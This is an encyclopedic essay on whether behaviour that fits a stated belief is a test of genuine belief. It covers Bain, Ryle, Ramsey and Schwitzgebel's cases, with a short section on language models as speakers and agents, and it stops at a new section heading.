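# Consistency between stated beliefs and behaviour as a test of genuine belief in people and AI systems

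## What does it mean to test a belief by behaviour?

Under the word-deed test, a stated belief, meaning what someone says is true or probable, is genuine only if the speaker's other behaviour fits it. If a man tells his friends that the ice on a pond is thin and then skates across it, most people watching would doubt that he believed what he said. People also apply the test to the investor who recommends a share while selling his own, and to the politician who praises state schools and pays for private ones. Philosophers have argued over it since at least the middle of the nineteenth century, because it bears on what a belief is. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to language models, the computer systems behind AI assistants, which state opinions and probabilities and also carry out tasks.

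To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not you are thinking about it at the time. A skater can believe that the ice is thin while he ties his laces and thinks about lunch. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A skater with a credence of 0.9 that the ice will break is nearly sure that it will, and one with a credence of 0.5 thinks it as likely as not. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and they must not be right merely by luck.

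To assert something is to put it forward as true. An assertion is sincere if the speaker says what he takes himself to believe; a lie is not. But sincerity doesn't settle whether the speaker believes the claim. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel points out that lying is only the simplest case in which people's words and actions don't match, since people also endorse a claim with complete conviction and then act as if it were false.

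The last term is disposition, a tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the stock example of glass in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He contrasted saying that a glass broke because a stone hit it with saying that it broke, when the stone hit it, because it was brittle. Brittleness is a disposition of the glass, not a second event alongside the blow. The glass was brittle before the stone hit it, and would have been brittle even if nothing had ever hit it.

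### Three things the test might claim

Arguments about the word-deed test often slide between three claims of very different strength.

One view is that people believe something only if they act, or are at least ready to act, in ways that fit it. On this view, a skater who crossed the ice did not believe it was thin, however earnestly he said it was. This view underlies the complaint "if you really believed that, you would have done something about it".

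Another claim is that behaving as a believer would is sufficient for belief. This claim is stronger and easier to refute. Suppose a second skater keeps to the edge all afternoon. He may think the ice in the middle is thin, or he may be staying near the bank because his children are there and never have thought about how thick the ice is. A defender of the claim has to count what he would do in other situations too, such as if the children went home or a friend called him from the other side.

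The most modest claim is that acting in line with a belief is evidence of holding it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour is from someone who holds the belief than from someone who doesn't. In an invented example, skaters who think the ice is thin in the middle keep to the edge 90% of the time, and other skaters do so 30% of the time. An onlooker who starts at even odds that a skater thinks the middle is thin, and then sees the skater keep to the edge, should move to odds of 0.9 to 0.3, which is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If the middle is roped off, everyone keeps to the edge whatever they think, so the same behaviour is no longer evidence of the belief and the onlooker should stay at even odds.

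Behaviour can be evidence of belief on almost any account of what belief is. Whether matching behaviour is necessary or sufficient for belief depends on whether readiness to act is part of believing or only one of its usual effects.

### From Bain to Ryle

Alexander Bain, professor of logic at Aberdeen, argued early and at length that a connection to action is necessary for belief. *The Emotions and the Will* (1859, revised 1865) holds that belief "has no meaning, except in reference to our actions". An animal with water at its lips needs no belief to drink, because the relief keeps it drinking. Running to a brook brings no such relief, so something else has to keep the animal going with as much energy as if it were already drinking. Bain called this belief, which here is a trust that the glistening surface ahead goes together with the end of thirst. He was willing to credit even the humblest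 insect with beliefs if it had a fixed home to return to. He also saw that belief in this sense has degrees, because a young animal that has found water only a few times sets off less eagerly than an old one.

On this account a belief is a reliance on some means to an end, but most of what an educated person believes is never a means to anything. Bain answered that believing includes being prepared to act before any occasion to do so arises. A man believes that the earth is twenty-five thousand miles round if he would stake a voyage on the figure. If he would hesitate, his alleged belief is "proved hollow", however often he has heard or repeated the number. Bain denied that people who assent to the findings of science, without being willing to risk anything on them, have beliefs about science in the proper sense. He said much the same of people who inherit a religion from their parents but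 don't act, hope or fear because of it.

In a note on whether the law can punish belief, Bain explained why he trusted deeds over words. Under a terrible threat, he wrote, he might affirm that three times four is six, but he could not live by it, because every bargain he made would go wrong. Many other propositions never meet a practical test, so people can assent to several that contradict one another without discomfort. The multiplication example is persuasive because people use arithmetic every day, but Bain's account has trouble with beliefs that they don't use daily.

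Bain maintained that action measures even beliefs about the stars. Nobody will travel to Sirius, but he believed that if it is a sphere, its circumference is somewhat more than three times its diameter, and he acted on the same geometry on earth. He also discussed his memory of having run up against a wall the day before to avoid a carriage. He counted this as a belief partly because it felt like other recollections that he did act on. An onlooker can observe very little in such cases. Defining belief as readiness to act keeps it tied to action but makes it hard to check, and Bain conceded that a conviction stays open to question until there is an opportunity to act on it.

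The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce brought Bain's idea into pragmatism, the school that explains the meaning of a thought by the difference it makes to conduct. Peirce held that a belief is a kind of habit that guides action. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, later took up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* connects the "pragmatist tendency" that Ramsey saw in his own work with Peirce and with Bertrand Russell's *Analysis of Mind*. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's philosophy, quotes his best-known image of belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer".

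The image of belief as a map comes from Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. It improves on Bain in one respect, because a map has contents of its own, which can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone is travelling. People going in opposite directions can use the same map, since it does not set their destination. Ramsey did not apply the image to everything people believe. In the same manuscript he treated a law of nature as a rule for judging new cases, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". This is again a readiness, but a readiness to make a further judgement. Ramsey also took a narrower view than Bain of who has beliefs of the kind worth assessing. *The Next Swan* reports that he distinguished beliefs held consciously, in words or images, from mere habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of food that once harmed it.

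In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. The believer says so without hesitation to himself and to others, agrees when other people say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. For Ryle, believing is being prone to all of this together, including what he feels and imagines as well as what he says and does.

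Bain tended to treat action rather than words as the real criterion of belief. For Ryle, saying that the ice is thin is itself part of the pattern that makes up believing it, along with skating warily. So when a man says the ice is thin and crosses the pond anyway, one part of the pattern is present and another is missing. It takes some further argument to show that the missing part should decide whether he believes it.

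For Ryle, to say that a dog tends to howl when the moon shines is to say that it will probably howl on a moonlit night, so one quiet night does not make the statement false. If "believes" also describes a tendency, as Ryle thought, then a man's crossing the ice once counts against his believing that it is thin, but does not prove that he doesn't. The claim that belief requires fitting action therefore has to be about what he usually does. Ryle thought that "know" instead describes a capacity to get things right. Yet a man who merely believes that the ice is thin can skate as warily as a man who knows it, and he may even claim to know it until someone asks him how he found out.

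### Why no belief predicts an action by itself

Ryle wrote that a person who knows the ice is thin will tend to act in these ways if he "also cares" whether it is thin or thick. This qualification matters a great deal for the test, because the prediction does not hold if the person does not care.

The man who said the ice was thin and then skated across it may have believed what he said and acted consistently with it. He may have wanted to fall in, for a dare or because he swims in cold water every winter. In that case, skating to the middle is what someone with his belief would do, and if he had thought the ice was solid, he would have brought an axe. He may have wanted to stay dry but thought the ice would hold near the bank, where he was skating. He may have thought a bear was behind him. Or he may have meant only that the ice was thinner than last week.

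Observers can also wrongly conclude that someone lacks a belief. A man who thinks the ice is a foot thick may still walk around it because he dislikes getting his boots wet. People act on a belief together with a goal and many other beliefs, including beliefs about what the action will bring and what else they could do. When someone's words and actions don't match, the observer has assumed something wrong about at least one of these, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which one.

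Credence complicates the test further, because the same credence can lead to different actions when the stakes differ. Suppose the short cut across the pond saves the man ten minutes, and he would give up fifty minutes to avoid a soaking. If he weighs risks in the usual way, by multiplying how bad an outcome is by how probable he thinks it, he will cross whenever his credence that the ice will break is below 0.2, since fifty times that credence is then less than ten. So if he says "it's thin, there's a one in ten chance it will go" and then skates across, his behaviour fits what he said. If he would give up five hundred minutes to avoid a soaking, the same credence of 0.1 should send him round by the path. Ramsey saw that this reasoning can be reversed to infer a credence from choices between bets, in an essay that Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, dates to 1926.

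If an unusual desire or an extra belief can always explain someone's behaviour, no behaviour could ever count against what they say they believe. Schwitzgebel addresses this worry using Ryle's example of a skater who believes the ice is thin. The skater may fail to warn others because the sun has blinded him, or because he would enjoy watching them fall through. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions, and he thinks that such failures do not count against the belief at all. But he adds that there must be limits, or one could save any claim about anyone's tendencies by excusing every exception. He does not work out where the limits lie, though he roughly suggests rejecting an excuse when accepting it would make the general claim useless.

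That is vague, but it suggests a sensible practice of settling the goal and the surrounding beliefs before looking at the action. For the pond, the onlooker would predict that the man will very likely take another way home if he believes the middle would probably give way, badly wants to stay dry, thinks his usual route goes over the middle, and can see another way. If he crosses under those conditions, the onlooker has learned something. The onlooker learns much less by working out what the man wanted only after seeing him cross, because some desire would explain almost any crossing.

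A behavioural test also needs to check whether the person has the skill to act on the belief. Ryle saw no contradiction in calling someone bad at practising what he is good at preaching, and his example was the critic who lays down admirable rules for prose in dreadful prose. Such a critic may believe every one of his rules but lack the skill to follow them.

### Language models as speakers and agents

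A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. In the first stage of training, the network receives passages from books, websites and computer code and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the network's numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text fluently. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on human or automated ratings of its replies and on tasks with checkable results, which shapes how it answers, refuses and acts. The finished model only produces text, so developers connect it to other software to let it act. They tell the model which tools it can use, such as a web search, a file editor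 or a payment system, and how to write a call to each one. When the model's output contains a call, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A model that works in this way is called an agent. Its statement that a file is dangerous and its command to open the file are both text produced by the same network, and a fluent statement is not evidence that the command depends on it.

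## Is readiness to act part of believing, or only a sign of it?

Suppose a man says the ice is thin but skates across it anyway, and nothing about his desires or other beliefs explains why. If readiness to keep off thin ice is part of believing that it is thin, he does not fully believe it. If that readiness is only a usual effect of the belief, he may fully believe it, and his skating is evidence against this that other evidence could outweigh. Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about what a belief is, and most defend one of four theories.

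### Four theories of belief

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer of it would. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) builds on Ryle's version and associates each belief with a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions people expect in someone who holds it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, these include going to the fridge for a beer, offering one to a thirsty guest, feeling surprised if there is none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. A person holds it if they match enough of the stereotype in the respects that matter in the context.

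If dispositionalism is right, a lasting mismatch between words and actions counts against belief by definition, because part of believing is missing. A single crossing of the pond is still only evidence about the skater's dispositions.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Seeing cracks or hearing a warning tends to cause the belief that the ice is thin, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make a person walk around it. Guiding action is part of the role, so a state that never guided action would fill the role only partly, and a mismatch between words and behaviour again counts against belief by definition. But some functionalists classify a state by the role that states of its type usually play. On their view, a particular belief could fail to guide action and still be a belief, just as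 a stopped clock is still a clock, so a mismatch is only evidence against belief.

Interpretationism is the view that a system believes what the best rational interpretation of its behaviour says it believes. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make most sense of everything a person does, including what he says. On this view there is no further fact about belief behind that pattern, so a mismatch between words and actions is, by definition, relevant to what a person believes here too. But it needn't count against the belief he states. If the skater turns out to love cold water, the best interpretation attributes a different desire to him and the same belief.

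Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays a certain role in the mind. Jerry Fodor and others pictured this as a sentence in a "belief box", where it is available as a premise for reasoning and planning. The same sentence in a "desire box" would be something the person wants to be true. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, state that conduct and feelings are evidence of beliefs because beliefs help to cause them, but are not what a belief consists in. So a person may have the representation and still act against it, because it did not reach the process controlling the behaviour. Representationalists still require a representation to work in a belief-like way, so one that never influenced anything would not count as a belief.

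### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Schwitzgebel invented three people to show how answers differ on what someone like this believes. One of them, Juliet, is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She often argues, sincerely, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks round the room on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised by an insightful comment when a black student makes it, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is clever. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, though her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

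Kaipeng has accepted the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, and he can recite them with conviction. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He is sorry when a good person dies, and not only for the people left behind. He also takes care to stay alive, only partly out of duty.

Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge, remembers the email when he sees it, and does the same thing the day after. He also forgets to leave extra time, and he persuades his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the cleaner's.

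None of them is lying or merely unsure. Juliet is confident whenever she argues for racial equality, but her reactions to individual people regularly go the other way. It would be wrong to say she has a credence of 0.6 in racial equality, because a single number would leave out both facts.

The cases also differ in whether a reminder is enough to end the mismatch. Ben's mismatch ends, at least for the moment, as soon as he remembers the email, and a note on the steering wheel would probably solve his problem. Juliet can undervalue the essay in front of her even while thinking about equality, so a reminder seems unlikely to help her as much. Kaipeng still trembles despite his arguments.

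### When a mismatch has an excuse

An excusing condition, like the sun in the skater's eyes, explains why a person did not show a disposition he has. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any, or even to admit that he has it. He would also have an excuse for staying silent if speaking would set off a bomb. Claims about what believers do always have unstated conditions of this kind, as do most useful generalisations. For example, people accept that traffic in Los Angeles slows down at around five on weekdays, even if the roads are clear on a public holiday.

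Suppose Joe tells a guest that there is no beer. Nobody is threatening him, he isn't lying, and he understood the question. We would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. This case differs from stingy Joe's in what else we can expect him to do. Stingy Joe still thinks to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and would offer it round if he stopped minding the loss. He fails to act as if there is beer only when his stinginess comes into play. The Joe who sincerely denies having beer probably won't go to the fridge when he wants one either.

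Schwitzgebel considers a rule that would excuse a failure confined to a narrow range of circumstances. He thinks the rule would add little, because asking whether a failure is confined in this way is much the same as asking whether the generalisation still broadly holds. He leaves the decision to practised judgement about how far the failure is likely to spread and how much it matters in the circumstances where it occurs. Some excuses are only partial. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer, it isn't quite right to say either that he believes there is beer in his fridge or that he doesn't.

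In an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, a visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon says sincerely that it will hold her, but trembles all the way across. Schwitzgebel has no doubt that she believes the glass is solid. Her behaviour deviates only narrowly from what she says, and the deviation is arguably excused, whereas Juliet's extends to the inferences she draws and her verdicts on particular students and applicants.

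Unlimited excuses would make the test as useless for Juliet as for the skater. Suppose a friend says that Juliet was tired when she marked that essay, that the applicant gave short answers, and that first impressions mean nothing. Any of these excuses may be fair. But if the friend can excuse whatever Juliet does, we can't learn what she believes by watching her. A friend could defend an open bigot in the same way.

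A useful excuse can be tested. If tiredness explains the low mark, Juliet should mark fairly when she is rested. In Schwitzgebel's story, she shows the same bias in the lecture room, on the hiring committee and at the shop counter, and no single condition accounts for it.

### Five verdicts on Juliet

Schwitzgebel compares five answers to the question of what Juliet believes. He takes four of them from philosophers who wrote about similar cases, and extends their views to Juliet's case.

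Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that people in Juliet's position believe what they judge. Their main argument is that belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence. Juliet based her view of racial equality on research, and she would presumably revise it if the research changed. That research doesn't affect her reactions to students. Gendler calls such a reaction an "alief", meaning an automatic or habitual pattern of response that can conflict with the person's beliefs. In her terms, Juliet has a racist alief alongside her egalitarian belief.

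Schwitzgebel replies that this contrast is much too sharp. When he starts parking in a new place, his habit of walking to the old one changes, sometimes at once and without thought. Explicit judgements, however, can be hard to change. He suspects many liberals would be very slow to give up their judgement about racial equality if good evidence came in against it, because it is tied to their politics. Juliet's reactions also include judgements, for instance that one essay is weaker than another, so judging and reacting are not separate in the way Gendler and Zimmerman's argument requires.

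Zimmerman also appeals to how we treat people, rightly noting that it would be out of place to call an absent-minded man like Ben ignorant, or to try to argue him into believing that the bridge is closed. But Ben can fairly call himself stupid for thinking that it was open. Similarly, we can praise Juliet for her grasp of the evidence, though we would hesitate to praise her for deep egalitarian convictions. So only some of the reactions that suit a believer fit Ben and Juliet.

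David Hunter holds that to believe something is to treat the world as if it were so, and that people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they themselves judge to be false. He compares this to a smoker who wants a cigarette but rejects that desire. On this view, Juliet would believe that black people are less intelligent while disowning that belief. If Schwitzgebel had to choose between the two beliefs, he would attribute the racist one to her, because it better fits the behaviour that her students and colleagues have to deal with. But he objects that almost nobody says "I believe that they are less intelligent, and I judge that belief to be false". He also argues that rejecting a claim is a way of failing to treat it as true, so an alienated belief is less than a full one.

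Darrell Rowbottom proposes that degrees of belief change with the situation. Juliet would have a high credence in racial equality at a debate and a low one in front of a new class. This fits Ben fairly well, since he seems to forget the fact about the bridge and then remember it. It is less convincing for Juliet, because she can have a racist reaction while sincerely judging that the races are equal. It also leaves unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, and we don't usually suppose that people's beliefs lapse when they think about something else.

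Perhaps Juliet believes both things at once. Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes this view to Brie Gertler, while Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, reads Gertler as counting only the states behind the unreflective behaviour as beliefs. The argument for two beliefs is that sincere avowal and a settled pattern of reactions are each enough for belief, and Juliet has one of each, with opposite contents. Schwitzgebel objects that this only causes confusion until someone specifies in which respects she is egalitarian and in which she isn't. After that, he can't see what the claim about two contradictory beliefs adds.

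He himself considers Juliet a case of in-between belief. She shows only part of the pattern, so it is right neither to ascribe the belief to her nor to deny it. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Whether to call it stable depends on who is asking, so we can say it is stable to a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not to a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, if someone wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, but we should say something different to a black student deciding whether to take her class. For a general description, he thinks we should say only how she acts, feels and reasons in different circumstances.

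This fits Juliet and Kaipeng well. It seems less informative for Ben, since "he keeps forgetting" already covers most of what anyone would want to know. Schwitzgebel can accommodate Ben's forgetting, because dispositions can be short-lived. He allows that all of Ben's dispositions may briefly fit the belief that the bridge is closed, so that Ben fully believes it for a moment, until some of them no longer do.

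### Siding with the avowal or with the conduct

The five verdicts reflect a more general disagreement, which Schwitzgebel (2017) describes in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* as one between intellectualism and pragmatism. Intellectualism is the view that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Pragmatism, in his narrow sense of the word, is the view that a believer must also live accordingly. Gendler and Zimmerman count as intellectualists about these cases. Hunter and Schwitzgebel are pragmatists, although Schwitzgebel stops short of saying that people who fail to live by a claim simply don't believe it.

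Intellectualism is attractive because it makes people good authorities on their own beliefs. If believing something is endorsing it, you can usually find out what you believe by asking yourself. Another argument for it is that a reflex is too crude to be a belief, so belief must require some sophistication, and perhaps only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are sophisticated enough.

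Marley-Payne challenges that argument by starting from Gendler's claim that beliefs respond at once to all the evidence a person has. He observes that what people say often doesn't respond this way. In one of his examples, a man insists that eating meat is fine, however much he hears about the industry, and changes his mind only when he sees inside a slaughterhouse. Another man reads a sound proof about the sizes of infinity several times before he accepts the result. By contrast, a baseball fielder who can't say where the ball will land runs to the right spot, because his movements respond to what he sees. Requiring sensitivity to all the evidence would therefore mean that the meat-eater's opinion isn't a belief, while requiring sensitivity to only some of it would be a standard that the state guiding the fielder also meets.

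Stephen Stich made a related argument that beliefs combine freely in inference and unspoken states do not. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state. A linguist who follows such a rule may believe that Chomsky is wrong if the rule holds, yet be unable to conclude that Chomsky is wrong. Marley-Payne accepts the example but denies that it is typical. He describes a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer pinned Rafael Nadal to one side, switched to the other and won the point with a sharp angle. Federer combined what he knew of Nadal, the court and his own strokes much too fast for conscious deliberation. Spoken knowledge can also fail to combine. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", although they can spell "deny" when asked.

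Marley-Payne concludes that any state counts as a belief if it guides action and is sophisticated enough. His examples show that the intellectualist can't exclude Juliet's reactions merely by calling them unintelligent, but they give less support to Schwitzgebel's verdict. Speaking is a kind of action, so the state behind Juliet's arguments also guides action, and on Marley-Payne's criterion she may well have two conflicting beliefs.

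Schwitzgebel argues instead from what we care about when we ascribe beliefs. One of his later examples is Daniel, a graduate student who says with passion that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as professors. He tells a man clearing tables in a diner that the work is just as valuable as writing philosophy, but it sounds false to both of them. He listens more closely to well-dressed people and steps aside for them in the hallway. Daniel is reporting what he would endorse when he says what he believes. Two custodians remark behind his back that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect, and they are predicting and explaining how he treats them. These two uses of "believes" usually pick out the same thing, but in Daniel's case they don't, and we have to decide which matters more.

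Schwitzgebel argues that how people live matters more than what they endorse, and that philosophers should keep a word as central as "belief" for how people live. They can call what Daniel endorses his "judgement". Schwitzgebel also worries that intellectualism makes people too comfortable. If Daniel can establish that he believes in equal respect just by checking that he agrees with it, he doesn't need to look at how he treats anyone.

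Schwitzgebel himself discusses a good objection to this. An intellectualist can keep "belief" for what people endorse, still insist that they examine their conduct, and use the word "alief" to discuss it. He doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that philosophers will pay more attention to conduct if "belief" already covers it. He also admits that Daniel would mislead most listeners if he answered "kind of" when they asked whether he believes in equal respect.

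So this argument doesn't show that the intellectualist is wrong about Juliet or Daniel. Both sides can agree about everything these people say, do and feel. Schwitzgebel accepts this, because he thinks these facts don't settle whether to call such cases belief, and that we should decide according to our purposes. The word-deed test can therefore show which dispositions Juliet has, but concluding that "she doesn't really believe it" is partly a decision about how to use the word "believe".

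### Do dispositions explain anything?

Representationalists think the question is less open than this. They object that dispositions describe what a believer does without explaining it. A brittle glass doesn't break until something strikes it, and someone disposed to keep off thin ice doesn't walk round the pond until some mental event makes them do so. If that event is the activation of a representation, then the representation explains the behaviour.

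They support this with experiments. In a simple one, people who have to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. The representationalist can say that the second group uses a representation containing two negations, which take extra time to apply. A dispositionalist can say that this group is disposed to sort more slowly, but that only restates the result he has to explain.

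Moore and Botterill add that most beliefs have no typical behaviour, because what people do depends on everything else in their minds. Socrates believed that the cup contained hemlock, and drank it. Someone who believes that it is half past six in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. It is hard to name any disposition that goes with believing that Napoleon died on St Helena, other than saying so when one wants to be informative. They compare defining a belief by its stereotype to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport.

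Schwitzgebel's 2002 account has a reply to the point about Socrates. Socrates is a serious problem for earlier dispositionalists because they wanted to define beliefs without mentioning other mental states. Schwitzgebel does mention them, so he can say that someone who believes the cup is poisoned avoids it if he wants to live. He also counts thoughts and feelings, and Socrates would not have been surprised when the poison took effect. The reply is weaker for beliefs about Napoleon, where there is little to appeal to except what a person would say, think and infer about the subject.

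He concedes more about explanation, offering his account as a supplement to representational theories, which he agrees have an important role in cognitive science. He regards both as models useful for different purposes. Once we know where a person's dispositions match the stereotype and where they don't, he says, scientists can ask why. This will satisfy someone who wants to know when it is right to call a person a believer, but not a representationalist, who thinks that a belief is whatever the best explanation of behaviour turns out to involve.

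The representationalist explanation of Ben is more detailed. Moore and Botterill suggest that he has stored the news about the bridge but fails to retrieve it when he is half awake and so drives by habit, or that an old belief about the best route still controls his driving. They explain a version of Juliet, who says that all races are equally beautiful, by separate streams of processing, only one of which is available to consciousness. A similar separation occurs in some patients with damage to the visual cortex, who insist that they can't see an object in front of them but still steer round it.

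Moore and Botterill distinguish having a representation from what a person believes overall, which can be vague when the representation reaches only some of the systems that produce behaviour. So they don't conclude that Juliet must either believe or not believe what she says. That brings them closer to Schwitzgebel than the argument about boxes and stereotypes suggests, but they still disagree with him about whether anything is left to discover once all the dispositions are known. Suppose a woman can't recall the name of an old university friend but picks it out at once from a list. Moore and Botterill would say that the name was in her memory all along and that she had trouble retrieving it. Schwitzgebel would say that she had partly forgotten it, and that once we know which prompts work and which don't, there is no further fact about whether she still believed that this was his name.

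## Does acting on a claim show knowledge?

Knowing a claim takes more than believing it, because the claim must also be true and the person must not be right just by luck. An onlooker can't see either of these conditions in the way someone acts, though people say "if you knew that, you'd have acted differently" about as readily as "if you believed that, you'd have acted differently."

*Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (Brown, 2008) describes a woman who is due to meet her partner for lunch at one. She stays in her office until noon because the train website shows an express at 12.20. The train does exist, but a hacker has replaced the current timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it. Most philosophers would still deny that she knows there is a 12.20, since she is right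 only because the two timetables agree. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published the best-known examples in 1963. The woman says there is a 12.20, leaves in time for it and catches it, as she would have if nobody had touched the website.

The word-deed test compares what a person does with what she says, which isn't enough to show that she knows what she claims. If she makes a claim about a train, an onlooker has to check the trains and ask how she came to believe it.

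Her behaviour does show that she holds the claim and can use it, which checking the trains can't show. Someone can read "12.20" aloud from a screen without taking it in, but if she packs up at noon and tells her partner not to order yet, she has connected the time with her plans.

Repeated success is better evidence of knowledge. A driver who turns left at a fork and finds the restaurant may have guessed, but someone guessing at ten forks would get them all right only about once in a thousand attempts. A driver who gets all ten right probably has a source of information. The evidence is his arrival, because a driver who announced "left" and turned left at every fork would pass the word-deed test ten times even if he never reached the restaurant.

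### The examinee who thinks she is guessing

On the standard view, knowing something includes believing it. So if someone's behaviour showed that she didn't believe a claim, it would also show that she didn't know it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford challenged this view with the example of a student called Jean, who is certain he knows no English history. Asked for some dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, Jean gets many of them right, to his surprise, though he feels he is guessing. Presumably he wouldn't have bet much on 1603, the correct year, or corrected anyone who gave another. Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it, because he had once learned it and still remembered it.

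David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge on, and Radford answered that perhaps it was clear. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried to get past this stalemate by asking people who weren't philosophers. They replaced Jean with Kate, who has studied the date many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She decides she has to guess and writes "1603".

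They wrote four more stories, two of them based on Schwitzgebel's earlier cases. Ben is listening to music and misses his turning, so he keeps driving towards the closed bridge. Juliet, in this version, is prejudiced against student athletes, although she has seen good evidence that they do as well as anyone else. Jamie has just watched a film about aliens that hatch in taps, and shouts at a friend not to turn one on. Tim has plenty of evidence that his wife is having an affair, but vehemently denies it.

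Passers-by on the University of Wisconsin campus each read one story and answered one yes-or-no question for a candy bar. Some said whether the character knew a particular fact, and others said whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, the examinee | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, the driver | 67% | 50% |
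| Juliet, the professor | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie, the film-watcher | 83% | 30% |
| Tim, the husband | 87% | 67% |

Across all five stories, 77% said that the character knew the fact in question and 41% said that the character believed it. The gap was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie, but not for Ben or Tim. When Kate wrote the wrong year, 1613, and so couldn't have known it, only 27% said she believed it. This counts against the explanation that people avoid saying "believes" when the stronger word "knows" is available, as they avoid saying "some" when they mean "all". The researchers also asked forty other people whether someone can know a thing without believing it, and 21 said yes.

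Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with Ryle's idea that "know" describes a capacity and "believe" a tendency. Someone may be able to juggle six balls even though most of her attempts fail. Similarly, Juliet has the capacity to act on what she has learned about athletes, even if she rarely does. On this account, failing the word-deed test is much weaker evidence against knowledge than against belief. If Juliet usually treats athletes as less able, she lacks the tendency, but we would need to see her fail even in favourable conditions to show that she lacks the capacity.

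Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, agree that Kate knows the date but argue that she also believes it. They distinguish consciously endorsing a thought from having the information available in one's mind. People still know that seven and five make twelve when they are asleep, so the belief that knowledge requires can't be conscious endorsement. Kate still has the date in memory, and it presumably guides her "guess". Her panic temporarily keeps the belief from showing, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when it is hit.

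They first repeated the survey of Kate's case, asking each person about both knowledge and belief. Just over half said that she knew the date but didn't believe it, which supported the original finding. Then they asked whether she still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind" even if she couldn't access it. This time, 61% said she both knew and believed it.

That wording nearly gives readers the answer, and the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggested to Rose and Schaffer that people might just be accepting a stipulated meaning. In another version, they left the question about Kate unchanged and added a classmate, Dave, who had studied just as hard and was sleeping through the exam. Most people (83%) agreed that Dave believed the date while asleep. Asked next about Kate, 47% said that she both knew and believed it, which was the most common answer. When the question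 was instead whether Kate was "disposed to believe" it, the figure was 55%. In each of the revised studies, roughly 20% still attributed knowledge without belief, which Rose and Schaffer suspect is mostly noise.

They treated Juliet differently because her conflict is lasting and can't be explained by momentary panic. They suspected that respondents' wish to condemn her affected the answers, so they replaced her with a professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. Answers were scattered, and the most common, at 37%, was that he neither knew nor believed that it was Saturday. Juliet's case is therefore weaker evidence for knowledge without belief than the first survey suggested.

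These surveys show how people use two English words, so they can't settle what knowledge is. But they suggest that the two sides mean different things by "belief". Rose and Schaffer mean little more than stored information that the mind can draw on, while Schwitzgebel means a broad pattern of acting, thinking and feeling. If belief is stored information, Kate believes the date despite her hesitation. If belief is the broad pattern, she may not fully believe it, but then knowing doesn't require fully believing. In either case, she can still know the date even though she doesn't act like someone who believes it.

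Kate's hesitation is still evidence against her knowing the date, because a student who had never opened the book would also hesitate and might write 1603 by luck. We say that Kate knew because the story tells us she had revised. If she still couldn't give the date that evening, when she was calm and had a few hints, it would be reasonable to conclude that she had forgotten it.

### The surgeon who checks her notes

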